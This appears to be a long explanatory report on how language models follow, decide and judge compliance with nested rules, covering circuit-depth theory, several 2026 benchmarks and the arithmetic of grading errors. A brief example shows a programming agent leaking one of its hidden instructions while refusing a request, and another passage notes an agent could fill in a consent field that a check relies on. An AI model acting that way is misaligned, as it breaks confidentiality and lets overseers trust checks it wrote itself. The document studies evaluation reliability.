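The federal rule on food assistance for students is nested four levels deep, even with its eleven exemptions written out. If the tree is already marked, a transformer could combine the leaf answers in about four layers. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) lists two Llama 3.1 models, released in 2024, with 32 and 80 layers. So the complexity theorem gives no reason to expect a large model to fail on a rule nested four levels deep. If a model does fail, it may have misread the wording or the log, or its training may not have taught it to combine the answers correctly.

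A model with a fixed number of layers can handle long inputs even on NC1-complete problems. Merrill and Sabharwal calculate how long for regular languages, which are the patterns that a machine with a fixed number of statuses can recognise, such as an account whose events move it among five statuses. According to their theorem, 32 layers are enough for sequences of up to 107 events, and 80 layers for about 440,000. Between those depths, every four extra layers double the length.

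Widening the model instead is much less efficient. Assuming the usual complexity conjectures, the width would have to grow faster than any polynomial to handle the hard regular languages at any length. Merrill and Sabharwal also found in experiments that the depth needed to train a transformer on these languages closely matched their theory.

A similar rough estimate is possible for formulas. Each round of the pebble game has three steps, and each step takes about one layer. A postfix formula with 1,000 symbols needs 11 rounds, or about 33 layers, plus a few to find the operands. Few written rules are nearly that long. But the estimate assumes ideal weights and a model that uses all its layers to evaluate the formula, while a single-pass judge also needs layers to read the policy and find the leaf answers in the log.

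### What training finds

The constructions prove that suitable weights exist, but training may not find them. Jerad and colleagues tested this with small six-layer transformers of about 1.2 million parameters. In the looped versions, the middle two layers repeated about log N times. They trained the models on a million formulas of up to 50 symbols, then tested how accurately they classified formulas of up to 500 symbols as true or false. The table gives the best accuracy from five training runs for postfix notation and for infix notation, which puts operators between their operands.

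| Notation | Fixed depth | Looped | Looped and padded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Postfix | 67% | 75% | 75% |
| Infix | 80% | 78% | 81% |

The gain from looping on postfix formulas fits the theorem, which covers exactly that case. But looping made no clear difference on infix formulas, and the fixed-depth model scored higher on infix formulas than any model did on postfix ones. Notation mattered at least as much as the extra depth. All the scores are far below the 100 percent that the looped construction achieves on postfix formulas.

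Scores between 67 and 81 percent don't show that a model evaluates the nested parts, because guessing from the top operator alone could produce them. If that operator's two operands are independent and each is true half the time, a model that always answers "false" for an AND and "true" for an OR is right three times out of four.

Chen (2026), in *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer*, reports much higher accuracy. Chen trained a depth-recurrent transformer, which applies a single block repeatedly, on formulas with nesting depths from 1 to 8. The model had about a million parameters and applied the block between 4 and 16 times in training. With enough repetitions, its accuracy stayed above 90 percent at depth 14. The next table compares it with three other models. The last column gives the accuracy on formulas nested more deeply than those in training, averaged over three runs.

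| Model | Parameters | Trained depths | Greater depths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-depth transformer | 6.4 million | 100% | 97% |
| Depth-recurrent transformer | 1.0 million | 100% | 95% |
| The same without its stabilising parts | 0.9 million | 100% | 97% |
| Universal Transformer | 0.9 million | 97% | 91% |

The stabilising parts are a gate that at first keeps 88 percent of the previous state at each repetition, and a scaling factor that keeps the block's early changes small. The Universal Transformer also repeats a block, but it learns when to stop.

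The looped, depth-recurrent transformer came close to the fixed-depth one with less than a sixth of the parameters. These results don't show that formulas of this depth require looping, because the fixed-depth transformer did slightly better. Its performance is consistent with the TC0 bound, which allows a fixed-depth model to handle any limited range of depths.

Looping made a larger difference when Chen tested whether models could tell if one point in a network was reachable from another. The models trained on routes of up to five links. The fixed-depth transformer scored 77 percent on six-link routes and fell to chance at eight, while the depth-recurrent model still solved eight-link routes.

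In the same task, information could travel only one link per repetition, so no model could trace a route of 12 links in a single repetition. A model that relied on tracing alone would score about 50 percent at that point. Models that Chen had trained to give the right answer after every repetition scored 65 percent, probably because they had learned to guess from clues such as how densely the points were connected. On routes of 10 links, these models did no better than chance even with enough repetitions, while models of the same size that Chen had trained only on the final answer reached 84 percent.

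## How accurately models apply and judge nested rules

Tests of commercial language models on nested rules cover three tasks. The first is following a rule, as when an airline's agent handles a customer as the refund rule requires. The second is deciding a case, in which the model receives the rule and a list of facts and states whether a refund is due. The third is judging compliance, in which the model reads the log of another agent's work and states whether that agent complied.

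A low score means something different for each job. An agent can understand a rule and still break it, for instance by miscounting the words in its reply. Deciding from a list of facts comes closest to testing the combining step alone, because the model can read most leaf answers off the list, while a judge has to find them in the log first. The newest model in the studies below is an April 2026 version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Developers have released stronger models since, so the studies are a better guide to where errors arise than to how often current models make them.

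### Following a nested instruction

IFEval, a benchmark from 2023, has 541 prompts with flat lists of requirements, such as a minimum length or a required keyword. Mao and Chen (2026) report in *IFHierBench* that even some models with fewer than 10 billion parameters now score above 80 percent on it. ComplexBench, from 2024, has 1,150 instructions and adds logical relations between the requirements, such as selection, where a condition determines which requirement applies.

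Mao and Chen's own benchmark places requirements on parts within parts of a response. One prompt asks for a news brief as a JSON object (a standard format for labelled data) with a headline and three bullet points. The headline must contain "report" and "policy" and be at most 60 characters long, and each bullet point can have at most 15 words. The benchmark has 600 prompts, 150 at each of four depths. At depth 0 the requirements apply to the whole response, while at depth 3 some apply to a part three levels down. Programs check every requirement. The table shows, for four of the seven models, the percentage of prompts where the response met every requirement.

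| Model | Depth 0 | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 | All prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 86.7 | 49.3 | 43.3 | 35.3 | 53.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.7 | 42.0 | 28.0 | 22.7 | 42.8 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 74.7 | 38.0 | 14.0 | 6.0 | 33.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 52.0 | 5.3 | 2.0 | 2.7 | 15.5 |

Mao and Chen ran GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 with a high setting for written-out reasoning, and they credit the planning in that reasoning for the two models' lead at depth 3. The evidence for this is thin, because they did not run either model without the reasoning, and DeepSeek-R1, which also reasons in writing before it answers, scored only 2.7 percent.

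Their "depth" also differs from the depth of logical nesting. A response passes only if it meets every requirement, so even a depth-3 prompt is a flat conjunction, without alternatives or exceptions. Something other than logical nesting must therefore explain the falling scores. Between depth 1 and depth 3, GPT-5.5's success on individual requirements rose from 59.8 to 66.9 percent, while its success on whole prompts fell from 49.3 to 35.3 percent. We would expect this if the deeper prompts simply contained more requirements. The steepest drop, from depth 0 to depth 1, comes when requirements first apply to sections within the response. If the checking program cannot find a section, every requirement on its contents fails too. Some individual requirements are also hard in themselves. Across all seven models, responses met a requirement on length in characters only 53.5 percent of the time.

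*Video-IFBench* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing rules with conditions. It contains about 1,500 instructions for more than 700 videos, and some of them form a tree. The model has to check each condition against the video, follow the matching branch, and carry out the instruction at the end of the correct path. Google's Gemini-3-Pro, the strongest model overall, carried out the right task for 64.6 percent of the trees with 2 to 4 levels and 55.6 percent of those with 8 to 14. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-397B fell from 40.5 to 22.2 percent, even when it wrote out its reasoning.

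These trees also take less depth to evaluate than their nesting suggests. Exactly one path contains only true conditions, so a tree is equivalent to a list of alternatives, each an AND of the conditions along one path, and two layers of gates can pick out the right one. Gemini's success rate also falls more slowly than it would if each level carried the same independent risk of error, in which case 64.6 percent at three levels would fall to about 31 percent at eight. This comparison is rough because the researchers sorted the trees by their deepest branch, and the correct path may be shorter.

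Liu and colleagues also varied the number of requirements in instructions with a single task and no conditions. With one to four requirements, Gemini-3-Pro met all of them 62.7 percent of the time, compared with 46.9 percent for nine or more. The much smaller Qwen3-Omni-30B fell from 40.1 to 3.5 percent. Adding leaf checks is therefore enough to lower scores sharply, even in a flat conjunction.

Another experiment kept the same conditions but moved the correct branch to a different place in the list. With written-out reasoning, Qwen3.5-397B chose correctly 76.5 percent of the time when the correct branch came first and 52.9 percent when it came third. Without written-out reasoning, the same move lowered its accuracy from 70.6 to 29.4 percent. The order of the branches does not affect which one is correct, so the rule's logic cannot explain these drops. The percentages are consistent with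 a sample of only 51 instructions, but six of the seven models did worse when the correct branch came third than when it came first.

Because several of the models come in versions with and without written-out reasoning, the benchmark also gives some idea of its effect. For Qwen3.5-397B, the percentages of responses that carried out the right task and met every requirement were as follows:

| Instruction | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
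|---|---|---|
| One task, no conditions | 36.5 | 48.5 |
| Several tasks, no conditions | 40.8 | 52.8 |
| Choice between branches | 18.9 | 44.9 |
| Tree of conditions | 7.9 | 28.2 |

Reasoning helped most when the model had to choose a branch or a path, but it did not always help. InternVL3.5-241B's score on trees fell from 10.4 to 6.5 percent when it reasoned in writing. Reasoning also gives a model the chance to recheck what happens in the video, so the gains don't confirm that a single pass lacks the depth to evaluate nested conditions.

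### Deciding a case from stated facts

Simpson and colleagues gave models the full text of a rule and an applicant's details as labelled values, such as age and flight hours. The prompt asked for the verdict before the explanation, so only hidden reasoning before the answer, not the explanation, could help a model reach its verdict.

The study has 225 scenarios. Of these, 99 concern two requirements for British naturalisation, and every frontier model tested on them decided all of them correctly. Another 68 concern an invented law on spacecraft crews, and 58 an invented construction insurance policy modelled on clauses from the London market. Under the spacecraft law, crew members need 500 flight hours and a pilot's licence. People aged 60 or over are exempt, unless the mission is orbital. Anyone with 1,000 flight hours is exempt in any case. If A means that the applicant has the 500 hours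 and the licence, B that the applicant is at least 60, C that the mission is orbital, and D that the applicant has 1,000 hours, this part of the law is

A OR (B AND NOT C) OR D.

Simpson and colleagues call this a three-level exception chain, but its nesting depth is only two, even with A written out as an AND.

In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 decided 61 of the 68 spacecraft scenarios correctly, counting the majority of three runs. All seven errors were wrongful rejections. The researchers then ran each of those seven scenarios ten more times and got no correct answers, so a majority vote could not have caught these errors. They chose the seven scenarios because the model had failed them, so the 70 extra runs don't measure its accuracy on nested rules in general. They had also written 20 of the 68 scenarios after seeing where models went wrong.

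The researchers then tried a targeted prompt, in which they told the model to evaluate each exemption independently and warned it about exception chains. Opus 4.6 wrongly rejected four applicants instead of seven, but it now accepted 20 ineligible ones, and its accuracy dropped to 44 of 68 (64.7 percent). It accepted applicants such as people with 499 flight hours and people on orbital missions who no longer had the age exemption. A second run with Opus 4.6 gave the same totals. GPT-5.4 had decided all 68 cases correctly with the plain prompt and got one wrong with the new one. The researchers systematically tested only this one targeted prompt, so a better one may exist.

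Most of the original errors then disappeared. In April, Simpson and colleagues repeated the tests with the same prompts, the same software and the same model names:

| Model | Rule | March 2026 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Spacecraft | 61 of 68 | 67 of 68 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Spacecraft | 62 of 68 | 60 of 68 |
| GPT-5.4 | Insurance | 56 of 58 | 74 of 74 |

The April insurance test included 16 new scenarios. Neither company had announced a new version. After 70 failures in a row, the improvement in Opus 4.6 is very unlikely to be chance, although Sonnet's two additional errors could be. A company that relies on a March test in April may therefore be using a model that behaves differently. The newer Claude Opus 4.7 made no errors on either rule in April.

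Because the old scenarios no longer separated the strongest models, the researchers wrote 20 harder ones for the insurance policy. GPT-5.4 at its default setting and Sonnet 4.6 each decided 19 correctly, and Opus 4.7 decided 18. All three wrongly allowed a claim that satisfied a later exception for large projects but failed an earlier condition that also had to hold. GPT-5.4 decided all 20 correctly at a setting that made it reason before answering. At its default setting, it did no extended reasoning on any of them. Its scores at the two settings differ by only one scenario, so they are weak evidence that reasoning helps.

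An earlier version of the study reported that GPT-5.3 decided only 3 of 11 insurance chains correctly. The testing software had cut off some of the model's responses before the answer appeared and scored them as wrong. The corrected figure is 7 of 11. The researchers also withdrew a claim that GPT-5.4 scored 7 of 11 with little reasoning, because a careful repeat gave 11 of 11.

All three authors are affiliated with Aethis, which develops a competing product, a rule engine that evaluates encoded rules with a solver. They report that the engine scored 100 percent on the 225 scenarios. This is weak evidence of its accuracy, because they used the same encoded rules to determine the correct answers.

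A fairer test uses LegalBench, a public collection of 162 legal tasks by other researchers. Simpson and colleagues chose nine of these tasks, with 949 cases in all. Claude Sonnet 4.6 extracted the leaf answers from each case, and the engine combined them. This two-step procedure gave the right answer in 94.8 percent of cases, compared with 91.8 percent for Sonnet alone and 92.6 percent for Opus 4.7 alone.

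GPT-5.4 scored only 62.7 percent, mainly because of the prompt format. On one task about contract clauses, it answered "yes" to 304 of 308 clauses. When the researchers removed the worked examples from that prompt, its accuracy on the 154 held-out cases rose from 53.9 to 92.9 percent.

The researchers picked three of the nine tasks because their rules suited the engine, and drew the other six at random. On the six random tasks, the engine's lead over Sonnet and Opus was small enough to be chance. Its lead was much larger on one of the three chosen tasks, which asks whether evidence is hearsay. On 47 cases, Sonnet scored 74.5 percent when it gave the whole verdict itself and 95.7 percent when it answered the leaf questions and the engine combined the answers. Part of this gain could come from better leaf answers rather than better combining, because the two-step procedure also told Sonnet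 exactly which leaf questions to answer, and the researchers had refined its hints on some of the task's cases.

In *OpenExempt*, Servantez, Lawsky and colleagues (2026) tested decisions on a larger scale, using the American rules on which property a bankrupt person can keep. They encoded the federal exemptions and those of five states, and wrote software that generates cases and computes the correct answers. They left out vague standards such as "reasonably necessary" so that each leaf check has a definite answer. The benchmark contains 9,765 cases. Across 13 models, accuracy dropped sharply only when a case needed a longer line of reasoning or contained obfuscating statements.

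The second of these findings matters for grading because an irrelevant statement leaves the rule formula unchanged. The first is harder to interpret because some tasks require more than evaluating a formula. The model must divide a person's property among exemptions with dollar limits, such as $4,450 for a motor vehicle, to protect as much value as possible. Servantez and colleagues vary one factor at a time, such as the number of possessions, in six of their nine groups of tests. But each new possession adds leaf checks and also has to share the same limits with the others, so the task becomes harder in two ways at once.

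### Judging another agent's work

Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, tested 18 models as judges. Each item in their benchmark, RuVerBench, contains an agent's output, one requirement, and a human label for whether the output meets it. Of the 2,458 items, 1,615 concern research reports averaging 7,100 tokens, and 843 concern logs of programming work averaging 49,400. Two groups of people labelled every item independently. They agreed on 90.4 percent, and the researchers settled the rest by rechecking the evidence.

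Each score is a balanced accuracy, the average of a judge's accuracy on met requirements and its accuracy on unmet ones. A judge that always answers "yes" therefore scores 50.

| Judge | Research reports | Programming logs |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.1 Pro Preview | 94.7 | 86.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.4 | 89.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.7 | 85.0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 88.1 | 71.6 |
| Human annotators | 94.5 | 90.5 |

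The best model in each column did about as well as the human annotators. The small Qwen model was nearly as good on research reports but much worse on programming logs. The logs are seven times as long, but they also contain failed attempts, repairs and changing states, so length may not be the main reason.

A judge can get a single leaf check wrong. In one example, condensed from a real case, a user asks a programming agent to paste a secret key from a settings file. The agent refuses, but reveals one of its hidden instructions in the refusal. The requirement is that the agent must not quote or paraphrase its hidden instructions. The judge decides that the agent met it because the agent did not reveal the key.

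Peng and colleagues removed requirements that combined several independent conditions, so their scores cover leaf checks only. Errors on these checks can add up quickly. If a judge recognises each met requirement 89.4 percent of the time and its errors are independent, it would pass a fully compliant agent on a five-item checklist only 57 percent of the time, even if it combined the answers perfectly. Errors can matter less in a nested rule, because some wrong answers don't affect the verdict.

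A benchmark's results can also depend on which model judges the responses. Liu and colleagues had two Qwen models of different sizes score the same responses. On instructions with one task, Gemini-3-Pro scored 52.3 percent with the larger judge and 64.1 percent with the smaller one. On instructions with several tasks, it scored 58.8 percent with the larger judge and 53.3 percent with the smaller one. The models ranked in much the same order with both judges, but these differences are larger than many of the effects that researchers attribute to depth.

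None of these five benchmarks has a judge grade a long log against a nested rule. One cannot estimate accuracy on that task by simply multiplying a score for deciding by a score for judging, because a judge that misreads a rule may also look for the wrong evidence.

### Why accuracy falls on nested rules

The number of leaf checks has the strongest support as a general cause of errors. Scores fall as leaf checks are added even to flat lists, which have no nesting, and deeper rules usually have more leaf checks. Neither the number of leaf checks nor longer text can explain the spacecraft errors, however, because the law and its leaf checks are the same in all 68 scenarios. The bankruptcy cases do suggest that distracting statements cause errors in other settings.

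Misread scope fits the spacecraft errors better. Simpson and colleagues list the results for five of the scenarios. In March, Claude Sonnet 4.6 rejected a 25-year-old with 1,500 flight hours on a suborbital mission, but accepted a 22-year-old with 1,001 hours on an orbital one. Neither had a licence, and both qualify because they have more than 1,000 hours. The results make sense if Sonnet attached the 1,000-hour exemption to the clause about orbital missions. Its formula would then have been

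A OR (B AND NOT C) OR (C AND D).

This misreading fits Sonnet's results in all five scenarios if the one applicant whose mission the list does not specify was on a suborbital flight. A model using this formula would combine the leaf answers correctly and still reach wrong verdicts. Five scenarios are too few to show that Sonnet read the law this way, but anyone with access to the model could check by asking it to write out the formula.

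Opus 4.6 made different errors. Simpson and colleagues suggest that most of the models treated the 1,000-hour exemption as dependent on age, which would explain why Opus rejected the 22-year-old. It does not explain why Opus rejected a 60-year-old with 999 hours and a licence on an orbital mission. That person meets the basic requirement, so the exemptions are irrelevant. Opus may have noticed that the mission cancelled the age exemption and stopped there. This would be a skipped alternative, much like that of the grader who stops at "missed the flight, so no refund".

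Some leaf errors look like failures of nesting. In March, GPT-5.4 wrongly refused an insurance claim on a £500 million project but allowed the same claim on an £800 million project. The policy lifts a restriction for projects of £500 million or more, so the formula and the correct leaf answers are the same in both cases. The model most likely misjudged whether 500 meets a threshold of 500.

The video tests are good evidence of position bias, since reordering the branches changed most models' scores. Position bias may also contribute to skipped exceptions, because an exception usually comes after the rule it modifies. The studies of how models decide did not vary clause order, so they cannot distinguish position bias from a tendency to skip exceptions.

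Limited circuit depth is the least plausible explanation for the failures in these studies. Shallow circuits can evaluate exception chains of any length, and the spacecraft law needs only two layers. GPT-5.4 also correctly decided 19 of the 20 hardest insurance cases without extended reasoning, which would be surprising if a single pass lacked the necessary depth. The failures therefore give no evidence that these models are limited by the barrier between TC0 and NC1.

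### An experiment to separate the causes

To find out which cause is at work, researchers would have to change one of them while holding the others fixed. They could start with invented rules of about 15 conditions and state every leaf answer in the prompt, as in "the fare is flexible: yes". This would remove most leaf errors. They could then make the following changes one at a time:

| Possible cause | Change | Result that would support it |
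|---|---|---|
| More leaf checks | Lengthen a flat conjunction | Accuracy falls as fast as on nested rules with equally many leaves |
| Longer text | Add irrelevant clauses | Accuracy falls although the formula stays the same |
| Misread scope | Replace the prose with a formula in parentheses | Most errors disappear |
| Position bias | Reorder the clauses without changing their meaning | Different cases fail |
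| Skipped exceptions | Choose cases in which a late exception decides the verdict | Errors concentrate in these cases |
| Limited circuit depth | Replace an exception chain with a branching tree of the same size | Single-pass accuracy falls on the tree but not on the chain, and written steps restore it |

In the last comparison, the 15-condition chain has a nesting depth of 14. The tree, in which each exception has two of its own, has a depth of only three but belongs to a family of formulas that is harder for circuits to evaluate. A model that has trouble with nesting itself should do worse on the chain, while one limited by circuit depth should have trouble with large trees.

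If the researchers chose the leaf answers at random, the first or second condition would decide the result of three quarters of all chains, and a model could score well without reading the rest. They should instead choose answers so that the first false condition falls equally often at every position. Half of the cases for each rule should come out true, so that a model can't gain by guessing from the top operator.

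Evaluating a 15-condition tree takes far fewer layers than a large model has. To test for a circuit-depth limit, the researchers would need trees with hundreds of conditions and models with different numbers of layers. If circuit depth is the cause, single-pass accuracy should collapse at larger tree sizes in models with more layers.

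## Choosing a grading procedure

A model, a program or a person can answer the leaf checks, and any of them can combine the answers. Graders who use language models have four main ways to divide this work. The simplest is an overall verdict, in which the model reads the policy and the log and answers only "complied" or "did not comply". In a written-out evaluation, the model first writes down the value of every leaf check and operator, such as "u = 1, c = 0 and m = 1, so the inner OR is 1". In split grading, the model answers the leaf questions and a few lines of code evaluate the rule formula. In fully coded grading, code also finds the leaf answers, for example by looking up the fare class in the airline's database.

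| Procedure | Cost of each case | What an auditor can check | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall verdict | One model call with a very short answer | The verdict alone | A skipped exception that leaves no trace |
| Written-out evaluation | One call with a longer answer | Every value the model wrote down | A final verdict that contradicts those values |
| Split grading | One call, or one for each leaf check | Every leaf answer, and the formula | A wrong leaf answer, or a wrong formula |
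| Fully coded grading | Almost nothing | The code and the records it reads | A database field that doesn't mean what the rule means |

The last two procedures also require someone to write and check the formula once, before grading begins. An auditor can ask the model to explain an overall verdict, but the model writes the explanation after giving the verdict, so the explanation is weak evidence of how the model reached it.

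Split grading can use many tokens if the model rereads the log for every leaf check. Asking twenty separate questions about one of the programming logs in Peng and colleagues' test would typically make the model read almost a million tokens, while asking all twenty in one call would make it read the log only once. However, separate calls prevent an early mistake from influencing later answers.

### Does it help to take the combining away from the model?

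*Structured Decomposition for LLM Reasoning* (Sadowski and Chudziak, 2026) tested split grading with 11 models on three tasks of 94 cases each. In one task, the model reads a passage from a scientific abstract and decides whether it describes a method applied to a specific problem. The rule is a flat conjunction of four conditions: one marked phrase names a method, the other names a problem, the text connects them by purpose or use, and the connection is not just a comparison or a list. The model judged the four conditions, and a logic program combined its answers.

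The baseline was few-shot prompting, where the model sees a few solved examples and then answers directly. In a third procedure, the model judged the same conditions and then gave the final answer itself. The table shows average F1 scores, which are high only if a model finds most of the positive cases and produces few false positives.

| Task | Few-shot answer | Model settles and combines | Model settles, program combines |
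|---|---|---|---|
| Method applied to a problem | 81.7 | 80.4 | 88.9 |
| Hearsay evidence | 73.2 | 75.2 | 75.9 |
| Clinical trial eligibility | 70.8 | 54.5 | 74.4 |

On the four-condition rule, split grading gained 7.3 points over few-shot prompting. The paper gives two different p-values for this gain, 0.034 and 0.008, and the larger one would not be significant after correcting for testing three tasks. The gains on the other two tasks could be due to chance, but the average gain of 4.6 points across all three probably isn't.

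Models do surprisingly badly at joining four answers with AND, but most of the gain from having a program do it comes from two models. On the four-condition rule, Claude 4.5 Sonnet scored 49.3 when it gave the final answer itself and 94.4 when the program did, and DeepSeek v3.2 scored 65.8 and 93.3. The median gain from using the program was only 2.2 points, and three models did slightly better without it.

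The two large drops more likely came from the models reopening questions they had already answered than from failures of logic. The clinical trial task also suggests this. One of its conditions is that the statement follows from the trial's criteria, which is the whole question, so the combining step amounts to copying that answer. Scores still fell by about 20 points when the models did this step themselves. The program may have helped mainly by holding each model to its own leaf answers.

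Since all three rules were flat conjunctions, the experiment gives no direct evidence about nested ones, but it suggests that the leaf questions need careful design. The hearsay cases come from LegalBench. Simpson and colleagues refined their hints for the leaf questions, then gained 21 points on that benchmark by having an engine combine Claude's answers. Sadowski and Chudziak gained fewer than three. They also tried asking each question in both directions, such as whether a statement was made in court and whether it was made outside court. This lowered the average score from 79.8 to 74.8, perhaps because each extra question adds a chance of error.

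Split grading failed when no rule determined the answer. On a task of diagnosing respiratory infections, it scored 14.5, while few-shot prompting scored 97.9. The models extracted the symptoms correctly, but the same symptoms fit several illnesses, so no formula over the symptoms could distinguish the cases.

### Checklists in an airline's policy

*POLICYGUARD* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) adds a judge to the airline tasks in τ²-bench. Whenever the agent is about to change a booking or issue a voucher, the judge, a second copy of the same model, reads the conversation and either allows the action or blocks it with an explanation. One version of the judge has only the raw policy. Another also has a checklist for that action, which a model generated from the policy, and marks each item "met" or "not met" before deciding. The table gives the percentage of the 50 airline tasks in which the agent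 succeeded on all four attempts.

| Agent and judge | No judge | Raw policy | Policy and checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 46 | 48 | 58 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72 | 74 | 78 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48 | 50 | 60 |

The checklist did best with every model, but for Sonnet and Gemini its lead over the raw policy is small enough to be due to chance. It made the GPT-5.4 judge more selective and more reliable. The judge blocked 59 percent of attempted changes with the raw policy and 44 percent with the checklist. In tasks where the agent should have refused, it let through 5 of 10 attempts with the raw policy and none of 14 with the checklist.

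When GPT-5.4 instead reviewed its own pending actions, with the same policy and checklist, it succeeded on 50 percent of tasks. The success rate was eight points higher when a separate call to the same model did the review.

Kang and colleagues also tested a strict version, in which any item marked "not met" forces a block, which is an exact AND over the checklist. It blocked 60 percent of changes, and in the tasks that required the agent to act, the success rate per attempt was 29 percent instead of 44. The strict judge also lacked the raw policy, so we can't tell whether that or the strict rule caused the drop. But the result is what we would expect if some items apply only in certain circumstances. The correct formula for such an item is (NOT circumstance) OR item, and a flat AND leaves out the circumstance. A judge with the full policy can mark the item as not applicable.

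Judges that had the policy still sometimes read rules too literally. A Gemini judge blocked a valid change because the customer had written "Yes, I confirm the changes and the payment. Please go ahead" instead of a plain "yes".

With GPT-5.4, the checklist judge added only about one cent to the cost of each attempt, and a typical check took 7.9 seconds. With the smaller GPT-5.4-mini as the judge, that time fell to 2.6 seconds, but the share of tasks with four successes also fell, from 58 to 52 percent.

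### Which leaf checks can code settle?

Fully coded grading avoids these delays. In *NOMOS*, Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) had a model translate the airline policy into rules once, in advance. Code then applied the rules to each action in microseconds, without calling a model. The share of the agent's attempted changes that violated the policy fell from 66.3 to 2.6 percent. This measure covers only the clauses the researchers could encode for reference. The agent also made far fewer changes, 116 instead of 353, although it completed more tasks.

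Code alone cannot grade many clauses. Kang and colleagues split the airline policy into 43 requirements and classified each by the evidence needed to check it. By their classification, 14 depend only on the details of the action, such as the number of passengers, and ten need the result of an earlier lookup, such as the customer's membership level. Code with access to the records could check those 24. The other 19 depend on what the agent and the customer said to each other, so a model or a person has to read the conversation.

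A model is not a safe choice for this sorting. In *Not Self-Decidable*, Rhodes (2026) gave four models 832 conditions from laws, company rules and benchmarks, and asked whether a fixed procedure could settle each one or whether it needed judgement. Some rules contain both kinds of condition, such as a rule that a firm must disclose material conflicts of interest within three business days. Code can check the deadline by comparing two dates, but deciding whether a conflict is "material" needs judgement.

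The four models agreed almost perfectly on clear cases, but they often disagreed, and in opposite directions, on 231 conditions from the EU's AI Act and guidance from FINRA, an American financial regulator. GPT-4o was the most cautious on these texts, where it called only 1 percent of the conditions that needed judgement "checkable". On 73 conditions from the rules of a working credit agent, it made this mistake with 71 percent of those that needed judgement. All four models made the mistake more often on the agent's rules, so their agreement was less reliable there. When they unanimously called a condition checkable, they were right 97 percent of the time on the regulatory text and 83 percent on the agent's rules.

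These percentages are rough because only 24 of the agent's conditions needed judgement and a model supplied the reference labels for the regulatory text. The four models are also fairly old, but a newer reasoning model that Rhodes added made the same mistake on 92 percent of the agent's judgement conditions.

A coded leaf check should read records that the agent can't write. The agent's rules are misleading here because they read like database queries. One forbids the agent to set the field "customer_consent_logged" to true without the customer's explicit consent. Code can read that field, but the agent fills it in, so the check would only confirm what the agent reported. If there is no record that the agent can't write, a model or a person should look for the consent in the conversation.

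### How leaf errors spread

Suppose a checklist has 20 items, a grader answers each one correctly 98 percent of the time, and its errors are independent. A compliant agent passes only if all 20 answers are right, which happens with probability 0.98^20, or 66.8 percent. An agent with exactly one violation passes only if the grader misses that violation and gets the other 19 items right, which happens with probability 0.02 × 0.98^19, or 1.4 percent. The grader therefore fails 98.6 percent of such agents.

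A test that contains only violations makes a grader like this look excellent because it leaves out the compliant agents that the grader would wrongly fail. If 100 of 1,000 agents have one violation each and the rest comply, the grader will fail about 99 of the 100 violators and about 299 of the compliant agents, so only about a quarter of its failing verdicts will be correct. For 95 percent of compliant agents to pass, each answer would have to be right 99.74 percent of the time.

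Taking the majority of three answers to each question would raise the pass rate for compliant agents from 66.8 to 97.7 percent, but only if the model's errors are independent across repeated answers, and often they aren't. When Rhodes had a model extract the same facts five times, it gave the same answer every time for 14 of the 20 conditions tested, including five of the seven that needed judgement. Errors on different questions may also be correlated, for example when the model misreads one message and gets several answers wrong. More compliant agents then pass than the calculation predicts, because the errors are concentrated in fewer cases.

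In a nested rule, the effect of leaf errors depends on the case. For example, the passenger with a flexible ticket who flew the outbound leg and then fell ill has h = 0, f = 1, u = 1 and c = 0. Suppose the grader gets each of the five leaf answers wrong 5 percent of the time, independently. Suppose also that the grader can tell from the log whether the agent paid, and that the airline wants refunds paid exactly when they are due. Then the verdict is wrong whenever the grader is wrong about whether the refund was due.

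If the passenger has a doctor's letter, m = 1 and the refund was due. The inner OR is false only if the grader reads u and c correctly and m wrongly, which has probability 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.05, or about 0.045. The route through the flexible fare therefore succeeds with probability 0.95 × 0.955, or 0.907, and fails with probability 0.093. The verdict is wrong if this route fails and the grader correctly reads h as 0, so the error rate is 0.95 × 0.093, or 8.8 percent.

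Without the letter, m = 0 and no refund was due. The inner OR is false only if the grader reads u, c and m all correctly, which has probability 0.857. The route through the flexible fare therefore wrongly succeeds with probability 0.95 × 0.143, or 0.135. The verdict is right if that route fails and the grader reads h correctly, which has probability 0.95 × 0.865, or 0.821. The error rate is 17.9 percent, twice as high as before with the same rule and grader.

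The number of critical leaves explains the gap. A leaf is critical if reversing its answer alone would reverse the value of the formula. With the letter, only f and m are critical. The refund would no longer be due if the fare were inflexible or the letter missing, but changing h, u or c makes no difference. Without the letter, h, u, c and m are all critical, because reversing any one of them would make the refund due. With a leaf error of 5 percent, two critical leaves suggest an error rate of about 10 percent for the formula, and four suggest about 20. The exact figures are slightly lower because two mistakes can cancel out. With a leaf error of 1 percent, they are 2.0 and 3.9 percent.

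The checklist is the extreme case. All 20 leaves are critical for a compliant agent, one is critical for an agent with a single violation, and none is critical for an agent with two.

A grader can use this to decide which answers to recheck. If a single wrong leaf answer makes the verdict wrong, correcting it would change the verdict, so that leaf is also critical in the grader's own answers. In both versions of the refund case, over 90 percent of wrong verdicts come from a single wrong answer. Rechecking two leaves in one version and four in the other would expose nearly all the wrong verdicts, provided the second check is more accurate than the first.

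### What a short justification must contain

An auditor can confirm a verdict from a set of leaf values that fixes the formula's value whatever the other leaves are. For the passenger with the letter, f = 1 and m = 1 prove that the refund was due. Without the letter, proving that the refund was not due requires h = 0, u = 1, c = 0 and m = 0.

Every justification has to include all the critical leaves, since omitting any of them would leave the result undetermined. It may also need leaves that aren't critical. If the passenger has a letter and the airline also cancelled the return flight, neither excuse is critical, because either is enough on its own, but the justification still has to cite one of them.

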